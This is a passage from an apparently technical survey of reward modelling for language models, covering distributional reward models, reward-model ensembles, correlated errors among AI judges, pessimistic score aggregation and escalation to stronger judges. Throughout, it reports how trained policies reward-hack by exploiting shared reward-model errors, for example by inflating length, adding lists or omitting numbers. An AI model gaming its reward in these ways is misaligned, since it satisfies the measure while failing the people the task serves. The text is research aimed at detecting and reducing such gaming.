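Even a correctly measured spread can have different causes. A 50/50 split could come from random choices or from lasting differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, also consider the possibility that everyone thinks the answers are tied and picks one only because they have to.

Saravanan and colleagues measure stable preferences by asking the same people twice. In all three cases, two different people disagree half the time. People who choose at random contradict themselves half the time, while people with stable preferences never do. Subtracting the rate at which people contradict themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other therefore measures how much of the split is lasting. Ties still look like random choices, so raters also need the option to abstain. The researchers confirmed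 this only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary labels per question. Collecting that many for every prompt would be impractical, but developers could study a small sample this way.

The predicted distribution can also be wide because the reward model lacks knowledge. Suppose raters unanimously give correct proofs a 5 and flawed proofs a 1, but the reward model can't tell them apart. Its best prediction for any proof is then a distribution with peaks at 1 and 5, the same shape that sharply divided raters would produce. Collecting more ratings of the same proofs would confirm that raters agree, but the peaks would remain until the model learned to check proofs.

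Siththaranjan and colleagues intended their distributions to represent hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data. However, training rewards any spread that predicts the labels well, whatever its source. Dorka also set out to model only the variation inherent in the data, but the quantile loss does not separate that variation from what the model failed to learn.

The shape of a diffusion model's distribution also depends partly on how developers run the model. By default, Wang and colleagues multiply the text's influence on each denoising step by seven. They chose this setting because it ranked responses best, with 65.6% accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench, compared with 57.6% when they left the influence unchanged. But only the unchanged setting samples from the distribution the network learned, so a setting that ranks responses well may not reproduce the spread of people's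 opinions.

### Which people disagree

A distribution for one response doesn't show which people gave the scores at each peak, or whether the same people disagree on the next question. Suppose 60% prefer the first answer and 40% the second on each of two questions, and the policy always gives the majority's answer. If the same people are in the minority both times, 40% of users get the answer they don't prefer both times. If the two splits are independent, only 16% do. If the two minorities don't overlap, nobody does, although 80% get the answer they don't prefer once. The reward model's predictions are identical in all three cases.

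The same problem arises when a model combines attributes. Suppose half the raters score a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every rater's overall score is 0.5. Dorka combines attributes by averaging their quantiles, which puts half the overall scores at 0 and half at 1. This treats the people who gave low helpfulness scores as if they had also given low safety scores. Seeing that the raters agree overall requires knowing each rater's scores on both attributes, and the two separate distributions don't include that information.

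Comparisons can also miss differences between people. If strict raters give both A and B low scores and generous raters give both high scores, each response's scores vary widely, yet everyone might prefer A. The bell-curve formula would still predict many votes for B, because it assumes that a person's reactions to the two responses are independent. A developer who wants to serve the people on each side of a split needs to record who gave each judgment, at least with a code that links each person's answers.

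### Whether the trained policy improves

Developers usually reduce the distribution to one number before they train the policy, such as its average, a low quantile, or the average minus some multiple of the spread. They can also use the distribution to find decisions the model is unsure about. When Wang and colleagues skipped the 30% of decisions about which their model was least certain, its accuracy at choosing the most helpful response rose from 65.7% to 72.2%. A scalar reward model could also skip close calls, but Wang and colleagues did not report how well that would work.

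The spread helped much less when the reward models had to make every decision. Subtracting part of it from the average raised their accuracy in choosing among 32 responses to questions with checkable answers from 57.6% to 57.8%.

Wang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with their reward model. The policy scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4.1, compared with 73.6 after training with a standard reward model built on the same underlying language model and 59.4 before either kind of training. The improvement over the standard reward model is small, and it did not come from using disagreement, because the researchers averaged all 32 draws across all 19 attributes into a single reward. A response that divided people could therefore get the same reward as one that everybody found mediocre.

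Dorka used the spread in training, with a score that gives more weight to low rewards. Compared with a policy trained on the average, the resulting policy had higher predicted rewards at the low end of the distribution and a similar average. But the same reward model was used for both training and evaluation. If the policy had learned to exploit that model's errors, the exploitation would have looked like an improvement.

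The experiments by Fang and colleagues are more informative about reward hacking, because a separate, larger reward model graded the policy. The mean-and-variance model without anchors soon led to reward hacking, much as majority labels had, so predicting a spread was not enough to prevent it. With anchors, the policy's scores stayed high throughout training. In best-of-N sampling, choosing responses by a lower quantile also earned better grades than choosing by a higher one. These results are the strongest sign here that a distribution can help against reward hacking, though the anchors may have helped by adding another model's judgment.

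None of these experiments asked people with minority preferences to judge the trained policy, and a cautious reward could make things worse for them. Suppose mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 to everyone else, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning it has the higher average, 1.2 points, but its low quantile is −1, so a cautious reward favours leaving it out. Like maxmin, this rule depends on where each person's scale starts. If the developer instead scores the omission as −10 for low-income students and the mention as 0, the cautious reward favours mentioning the grant.

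## Ensembles of reward models and the errors they share

A reward model that predicts a whole distribution can still predict the wrong one, and its output won't show the error. One way to catch such errors is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. If one member overrates a response and the others don't, the average of their scores will be closer to the truth than that member's score, and harder for a policy to exploit. This only works to the extent that the members make different mistakes.

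### How to make the members differ

Training a reward model twice in exactly the same way would produce two copies with identical errors. Developers can introduce differences at several points, often by changing the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training.

| What varies | How the members differ | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Data sample | Each trains on a different random selection of the comparisons | The pretrained language model, and the raters' common habits |
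| Fine-tuning seed | Each starts with a different random last layer or sees the comparisons in a different order | The pretrained language model and all the comparisons |
| Pretraining seed | Each starts from a separately pretrained language model | The model's design, the source of its text and the comparisons |
| Model family | Each starts from a different company's language model | Probably much of the same public text, and sometimes the comparisons |

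Pretraining a language model costs far more than fine-tuning one, so it is tempting to start every member from the same pretrained model.

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each of J members has an error with mean zero and variance σ² across responses. If the errors are independent, the error of the members' average score has variance σ²/J. With four members, the typical error is half as large as with one.

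### Five pretraining runs

To find out which differences matter, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five models at each size differed only in their seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

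On new comparisons similar to the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Their differences appeared when the researchers used one of them to choose the best of 64 summaries and then scored its choice with the others:

| Reward model that scored the summary | Average reward of a random summary | Average reward of the chosen summary |
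|---|---|---|
| The one that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Others with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Others with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 |

The reward model overrated its own choice by 0.53 compared with models that had different pretraining. Models that shared its pretraining but were fine-tuned separately overrated the choice by about half as much.

The researchers then built ensembles of five members and averaged their scores. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't fix the level of the rewards, so a median or minimum across members could be meaningless. To address this, they also trained the members to keep the sum of the two rewards in each comparison close to zero. A larger reward model scored the summary selected from 64 candidates above one from the starting policy on 85.3% of prompts when a single reward model was used for selection, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members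 differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining seed. For helpful answers selected from 32 candidates, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

Reinforcement learning optimises the reward more strongly than choosing among 64 summaries does. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for policies trained with 770-million-parameter reward models to summarise Reddit posts. A smaller KL coefficient β lets the policy move further from its starting model.

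| KL coefficient β | Single reward model | Ensemble with different fine-tuning | Ensemble with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

When β fell from 0.03 to 0.01, policies trained with a single reward model or with the fine-tuning ensemble got worse, which is a sign of reward hacking. The policy trained with the pretraining ensemble kept improving. But with the smallest reward models, even that policy's score dropped, from −0.34 to −0.82 over the same range.

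The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore also used a general AI judge that had not seen those comparisons. This judge still rated the ensembles above single reward models, but it detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model had.

### Faults that the whole ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the trained policies wrote and found several faults that varying the pretraining didn't prevent. In the conversation task, about half of the policy's answers contained lists after training with the ensemble. Lists appeared in only about 8% of the responses that raters had compared, and were no more common among the preferred responses than the rejected ones. Three of the five reward models in the ensemble produced the same habit when used alone.

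Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Raters had slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, but training took both well beyond anything the raters had seen. In the news task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Leaving out numbers avoids the risk of getting them wrong, and every member of the ensemble rewarded it. Neither kind of ensemble improved results much on that task.

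According to the researchers, ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls and underestimate their uncertainty about responses unlike the training data. If raters slightly prefer longer summaries, each member can learn that longer is better, and the comparisons don't show when a summary is too long. As training pushes the policy towards very long summaries, all the members keep scoring longer ones higher, so they agree. Levins's argument for comparing several false models fails in the same way when the models' errors have a common source.

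### How many independent judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a shared error reduces the benefit of averaging. Their analysis applies to reward models and to AI judges, and they call both "judges". Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, so that ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The sum of J errors has J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

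σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

The first term shrinks as developers add judges, but the second grows towards ρσ². The ensemble is therefore only as good as this number of independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Judges in the ensemble | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2 |

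A hundred judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth just under two independent judges. Four judges with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more, so finding judges that make different mistakes can matter much more than finding more judges.

Optimisation also favours responses that the judges overrate. For best-of-N sampling, Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this effect. If the judges have no general tendency to overrate responses to the prompt, and extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the average overrating of the chosen response is at most

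√(2v · ln N)

where v bounds the spread of the average error and equals its variance if the errors follow a bell curve. With σ² = 1 and N = 32, the limit is 2.63 for a single judge. For an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.86. But if the developer then samples 1,024 responses instead of 32, the limit returns to 2.63. More search can therefore cancel the protection that even an unlimited ensemble provides.

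These are upper limits, so the actual overrating may be much lower. They apply only if the judges' errors stay as well behaved on later responses as on earlier ones. Under that condition, the limits hold even for a search that reacts to the judges' scores, but developers can't assume the condition holds when a policy keeps learning from those scores.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

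Developers might hope to find overrated responses by looking for disagreement. To see how well that works, suppose each judge's error has two independent parts, one that all the judges share and one of its own. The judge's own part makes its score differ from the others and shrinks when developers average the scores. The shared part moves every score equally, so it creates no disagreement and remains in the average. For four judges whose errors each have a variance of 1, this gives:

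| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Average disagreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Disagreement here means the variance of the four scores for one response. As the judges' errors become more alike, the average gets less reliable and the judges agree more, so low disagreement does not show that the average is accurate.

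In each row, the last two columns add up to 1, so someone who knew the total variance of a judge's error could subtract the disagreement and find the rest. But measuring that total requires knowing the true quality of the responses. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores can't supply it. Suppose every judge scores a response with a list 7 and a response without one 5. There are at least two explanations:

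| | True quality with a list | True quality without a list | Error with a list | Error without a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judges are right | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The judges all favour lists | 6 | 6 | +1 | −1 |

The scores are 7 and 5 in both cases. The general proof takes the same step for any set of responses. It adds some amount h to a response's true quality and subtracts h from every judge's error. Each score is quality plus error, so the scores and anything a developer could calculate from them stay the same. Adding judges, changing the voting rule or studying the judges' disagreements more closely would not help. Developers need either information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the form of shared errors.

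The outside check could be a calculation, a test of the code or a careful human judgment. A stronger AI judge is riskier because it makes its own mistakes. If it underrates a response, every judge in the ensemble will appear to have overrated it, which looks like a shared error. Two outside checks can solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's, because the checks' errors then cancel when developers compare the two sets of measurements.

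Such checks are hard to find where people most need them. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means that the two models can't both be good measures of quality on open-ended prompts.

Disagreement can still help detect errors that judges don't share, though the signal may be weak. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles from a single pretrained model, giving each member a new random last layer and about half of the comparisons. To measure the members' errors, they trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained the ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions.

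The correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error. Having people label the comparisons on which members disagreed most produced reward models no more accurate than having them label comparisons chosen at random.

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, and later results from Eisenstein and colleagues fit that suspicion. Gleave and Irving studied only summarisation, using models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so disagreement might be more informative in other settings.

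### A test with maths problems

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of reward models on 320 maths problems from GSM8K, a standard set. The outside check was whether a response's final answer exactly matched the known one. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 responses to each problem. They used 200 problems to set up the aggregation rules and estimate the reward models' errors, and kept the other 120 for the final test. They tried all 31 possible combinations of five reward models, from single models to all five, so they could compare the full ensemble with the average result of a single model.

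With 32 responses to choose from, the average of five judges picked a correct answer more often than a single judge did. The difference was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about three more correct answers over the 120 problems. Averaging also reduced the inflation of the chosen response's score by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). It was therefore better at preventing exaggerated scores than at finding correct answers.

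The researchers also compared the plain mean with five other aggregation rules, including the minimum, a penalty for disagreement and two methods that try to account for correlated errors. The mean chose a correct answer for 12 of the 120 problems, the best single judge for 9, and the remaining rules for 11 to 13. No rule was reliably better than the mean. For 44 problems, at least one response was correct, so every rule failed on most of the problems where it could have chosen a correct answer.

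The generator solved only 3% of the problems, which left few correct answers for any rule to select. The test also covered only one task. A stronger generator would produce more correct answers but might also produce more convincing wrong ones, so it is hard to predict whether the rules would still perform so similarly.

In a separate test with 200 prompts, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 responses to choose from, going from one reward model to four cut the overrating of the chosen response from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. The test used another reward model to measure true quality, and that model's errors may have made the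 four look more alike than they were.

### AI judges from different companies

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examines whether judges from competing companies are more independent. Kohli tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the most common human label.

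The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors would have reached 94%.

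Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas judges with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's approval of a factual claim is likely to be a shared mistake and checks those claims against evidence.

Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the errors they shared. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Statistical methods that give some judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. This figure excludes one unstable method that helped on some datasets and hurt on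 another.

These models sorted sentences, which is different from scoring long responses. But Kohli found a similar result on RewardBench, where the nine judges chose between pairs of responses and were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. A developer would need some correct answers to identify the best judge, so this comparison also depends on an outside check. Kohli's panel dates from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may share more or fewer errors.

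Models also share errors when they answer questions instead of judging answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The majority vote discarded useful disagreement whenever the correct models were in the minority.

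### When people are divided

Some of what Kohli counted as error may be value disagreement or a different reading of the sentences. All nine judges were wrong about 51 pairs, and for 22 of those, no answer had the support of half the people. On average, 35% of people gave the answer Kohli marked as the panel's mistake. But this doesn't fully explain the correlation, because on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

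Kohli also checked whether the judges' votes reflected the spread of human answers, by measuring the share of votes that would have to change for the panel's proportions to match the people's. That share was 0.19 for the third of pairs on which people agreed most and 0.35 for the third on which they were most divided. Some mismatch is unavoidable with nine votes, but nine people drawn at random would differ from the larger group by only about 0.18, even if opinion was split evenly three ways. The panel was therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of people, especially where people disagreed.

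If reward models are trained on pooled comparisons from raters who split 60/40, every member of an ensemble can learn the same reward gap, and the ensemble then shows no sign that the raters disagreed. Adding members doesn't produce one that represents the 40%. Disagreement in such an ensemble mostly reflects what its members failed to learn, so the ensemble may help against reward hacking without representing minority preferences.

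### Merging the members into one model

An ensemble of ten reward models needs about ten times as much computing as one model to score each response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the members' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of their scores. This produces a single reward model that needs no more computing to run than one member.

A network's output isn't a simple sum of its weights, so averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a network that performs badly. But when reward models start from the same pretrained model, their weights stay close enough that the averaged model performs at least as well as its members do on average. To make the members differ, the researchers varied the order of the data, the training settings and the point in an earlier stage of fine-tuning from which each one started.

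When members differ only slightly, averaging their weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their scores. But the results can differ for features that only some members learn. Suppose a share p of the members learn a feature of a response, such as its length. Averaging all the members' scores gives that feature a strength of p. In a simplified two-layer network, where one layer detects the feature and the next uses it, averaging the weights reduces the feature's weight in each layer to p, so its strength becomes p².

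In the merged model, a feature that 90% of members learned keeps a strength of 0.81, while one that only 20% learned falls to 0.04. Merging therefore favours whatever most members learned, which helps when the rarer features come from bad labels. With a quarter of the training labels reversed, the merged model reproduced fewer of the false labels than averaging the members' scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

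Ramé and colleagues then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. An AI judge preferred the policy trained with a merged reward model to one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. That judge had also labelled the training comparisons, so the result shows that merging captured the judge's preferences better, but not necessarily people's. Scores from a separate, larger reward model showed that merging delayed reward hacking without eliminating it. Merging ten members instead of six delayed it further but didn't improve the policy's peak performance. Merging two members also worked better than averaging two members' scores, but the researchers did not test averaging with more than two.

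Merging takes little compute, but it requires members with the same pretraining, so it can't use differences in pretraining, the source of variety that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. It also doesn't remove errors that all the members share, such as rewarding length, because a feature that every member learned has p = 1, and 1² is still 1.

The researchers treat inconsistent preferences mainly as noise, which makes p² an advantage. But a preference held by a minority of raters may appear in few comparisons, so fewer members may learn it. Merging could then weaken it more than averaging the scores would, although the experiments did not test this. A merged model gives only one score, so developers who want to see where the members disagree have to keep the originals and run them on at least a sample of responses.

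## Penalising or escalating responses on which reward models disagree

Developers who keep the separate scores from an ensemble of reward models can lower the reward for a response on which the models disagree, so that the policy gains less from exploiting errors in some of them. They can also send the response to a stronger AI judge or a person. Both approaches treat disagreement as a sign that some of the scores are wrong, which makes sense when the disagreement comes from errors but not when it comes from different values.

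### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose ten reward models score a response that cites invented sources. Eight of them overrate it and give it 2, while the other two give it −1. The mean score, m, is 1.4. The variance, v, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 1.44. Three common aggregation rules turn the ten scores into very different rewards:

| Rule | Formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|
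| Mean | m | 1.4 |
| Minimum | The lowest score | −1 |
| Variance penalty | m − λ · v | 0.68 if λ is 0.5 |

The minimum and the variance penalty are forms of pessimism, which means lowering a response's reward when the reward is uncertain. If all ten models give an honest response a score of 1, both rules rank it above the response with invented sources, while the mean ranks it below.

Taking the minimum score prevents overrating as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, and it has no settings to tune. But if a single model underrates a good response, the minimum will be too low. The variance penalty is more flexible, because λ controls how much disagreement lowers the score.

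Both rules require scores that are comparable across reward models, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't guarantee. If one reward model scored every response 3 points higher than another, a variance penalty would penalise a meaningless difference. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) checked for this in ten identically trained reward models by comparing the gap between each model's scores for two responses, which a constant shift can't change. The gaps also varied, so the models did disagree.

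### Testing the rules against reward hacking

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test of these rules on language models. Having people judge every response would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. Reward hacking would then appear as a falling gold score while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Because human raters often disagree on a quarter of comparisons or more, the researchers also made a version of the dataset with 25% of the labels reversed.

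Each ensemble had five reward models that were trained on the same data and differed only in random seed. In best-of-N sampling, the researchers chose among up to 12,500 responses from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 70–75% when some labels were reversed. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no reward hacking, but the mean did when some labels were reversed.

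Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the policy's gold score.

They also measured how much the ensemble disagreed during training. With reversed labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty (λ = 0.1). The policy was therefore moving towards responses that only some of the models overrated, and the penalty mostly stopped it. Ensembles of four worked about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The benefit remained with larger reward models or more data.

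In this experiment, though, every disagreement came from error, because the gold model defined the correct answer and the reversed labels were wrong. Human raters who disagree 25% of the time may instead be expressing a preference that the policy ought to respect. The results are good evidence that pessimism can reduce reward hacking, but the experiment couldn't test how it affects people with minority preferences.

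Pessimism doesn't always help, even against reward hacking. In Afrin and Shihab's test on maths problems, no rule reliably beat the mean. Penalising disagreement also can't detect an error that all the reward models share.

### One formula behind the three rules

The experiments leave open which rule to use and how large λ should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who wants to make a response's reward as low as possible. The adversary starts with the distribution of scores, p, and can replace it with another distribution, Q, that gives more weight to the low scores. The further Q is from p, the more the adversary pays. The adversary's best choice minimises

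E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The first term is the average score under Q, and the second is the cost of changing the distribution. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to one, gives

Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

This is the formula for the optimal policy with the sign reversed. The policy shifts probability towards high rewards, and the adversary shifts it towards low ones. Taking logarithms shows that the adversary's cost, β · KL(Q ‖ p), equals −E_Q[r] − β log C. When this is added to E_Q[r], the two averages cancel and leave the cautious reward:

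r_cautious = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

In the example with ten reward models, suppose β is 1. The adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%, which lowers the weighted average score from 1.4 to −0.50. Adding the penalty of 0.93 for changing the weights gives a cautious reward of 0.43.

If β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much and the cautious reward approaches the mean. If β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score almost for free, so the reward approaches the minimum. Between these limits, the formula expands into a series that begins

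m − v/(2β) + …

Keeping only these terms gives the variance penalty, with λ equal to 1/(2β). The remaining terms are zero if the scores follow a bell curve, but the ten scores in the example form two separate groups:

| β | Cautious reward | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −70.6 |

At β = 0.25, the variance penalty already lowers the reward below −1, the worst score any of the models gave. A very low reward could make sense if the scores followed a bell curve, which has no lowest value, but no weighted average of these ten scores can be as low as −1.48.

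Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a distribution's shape is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five models. They also note that the minimum uses only the lowest score, which may explain why it can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

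Hahami and colleagues use the policy's KL coefficient for β in their formula, so developers don't have to choose λ. They acknowledge that the two settings do different jobs and needn't be equal. The choice matters a great deal. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 in a run with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula would have set λ at 50. At such low coefficients the exact cautious reward is nearly the same as the minimum, so using one value for both settings commits a developer to something close to the worst case. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether their formula would beat a λ chosen by trial and error.

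They also derive an optimistic version from Bayesian reasoning, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises the reward. At β = 1, the response with invented sources scores 1.79, which is above its mean reward. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't require pessimism. The argument for pessimism is that training selects for overrated responses.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Developers can also be pessimistic with a single reward model if they have another sign that its score is unreliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use the unfamiliarity of a response as that sign. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward.

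They tested this on questions with checkable answers, choosing among up to 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. The small network learned only from the maths problems in GSM8K, so the other two tests were unfamiliar to it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Test | Reward only, at the best N | Reward only, N = 512 | Reward and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
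| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the reward alone, accuracy eventually fell as N increased, and on BIG-Bench Hard it collapsed. The penalty prevented most of this decline. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response worked best, which is mostly evidence that the reward model was poor on those tests.

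For one maths problem, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first. The penalty favoured responses that resembled typical ones, which helps when typical responses are usually right. An original poem or an unusual but sincere opinion would also look unfamiliar, and Yu and colleagues didn't test the method on such responses.

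### Does caution ever increase reward hacking?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that caution can make reward hacking worse. The team first fitted a 14-billion-parameter policy to human-style preference data by direct preference optimisation, using a KL coefficient of 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. They then trained each version on GSM8K problems with an ensemble of three reward models and compared its rewards with its accuracy. Their measure of damage from reward hacking rose from 31.1 at the lowest coefficient to 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

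"Pessimism" there means keeping the policy close to its starting model in the first stage. In the second stage the policy maximised the plain mean of the three scores, so the experiment didn't test the minimum, the variance penalty or any other penalty for disagreement.

The result is also weaker than it looks. The experiment had only one run at each coefficient. The coefficient also affected the penalty in the second stage, so the first stage may not have caused the difference. The measure of damage adds up the times when reward had improved more than accuracy, relative to their starting values. For most of training, accuracy had improved more than reward, and in one run the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests that the measure divided by a starting value close to zero.

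Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high coefficient makes the policy's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to genuinely improve. But the variety they measured was nearly identical in all three versions, and their own proof implies that it should rise with the coefficient. They did find slightly more disagreement between reward models at higher coefficients. At most, the study is a reason to test whether cautious early training makes later training safer, not evidence against penalising disagreement.

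### Asking a stronger judge

A penalty steers the policy away from a doubtful response without any check on whether the response was good. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead send doubtful cases to a better judge. Their reward model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 6,800 human comparisons. Given two responses, it predicts the difference between their rewards and measures how unlike its training data the pair is. If that measure exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before answering, decides which response is better or declares a tie.

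On RM-Bench, a test in which a response's style can distract from its content, Xu and colleagues compared this method with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy when sending uncertain pairs | Accuracy when sending random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
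| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty clearly made better use of the judge, although the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. Scoring the whole test took about 9 minutes with the reward model alone and 94 minutes with the judge alone.

The benefit for a trained policy was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests graded by AI, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons when trained without the judge. It won 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of pairs during training, and 28.5% when the judge handled a similar number of random pairs.

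The judge was right 95.7% of the time on maths, compared with 59.5% for the reward model, and 87.8% of the time on code, compared with 54.2%. On safety, it was less than one percentage point better. Escalation therefore helped most where careful reasoning could find a correct answer.

Xu and colleagues escalate responses to a stronger judge based only on how unfamiliar they are to the reward model, because they expect a stronger judge to help little when preferences are almost evenly split.

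They suggest that developers could also send the most uncertain cases to people, but they didn't test this. A person can check a citation or notice that a proof is wrong. But if 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, asking one person records only that person's preference, and the training data will show no disagreement. Asking several people and keeping the split would at least show that the question is contested.

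Allowing ties helps a little. A tie sets the reward gap to zero, so training doesn't push the policy towards either answer. But the policy then keeps its starting model's balance between A and B, which may be far from 60/40.

### Choosing what to check before training

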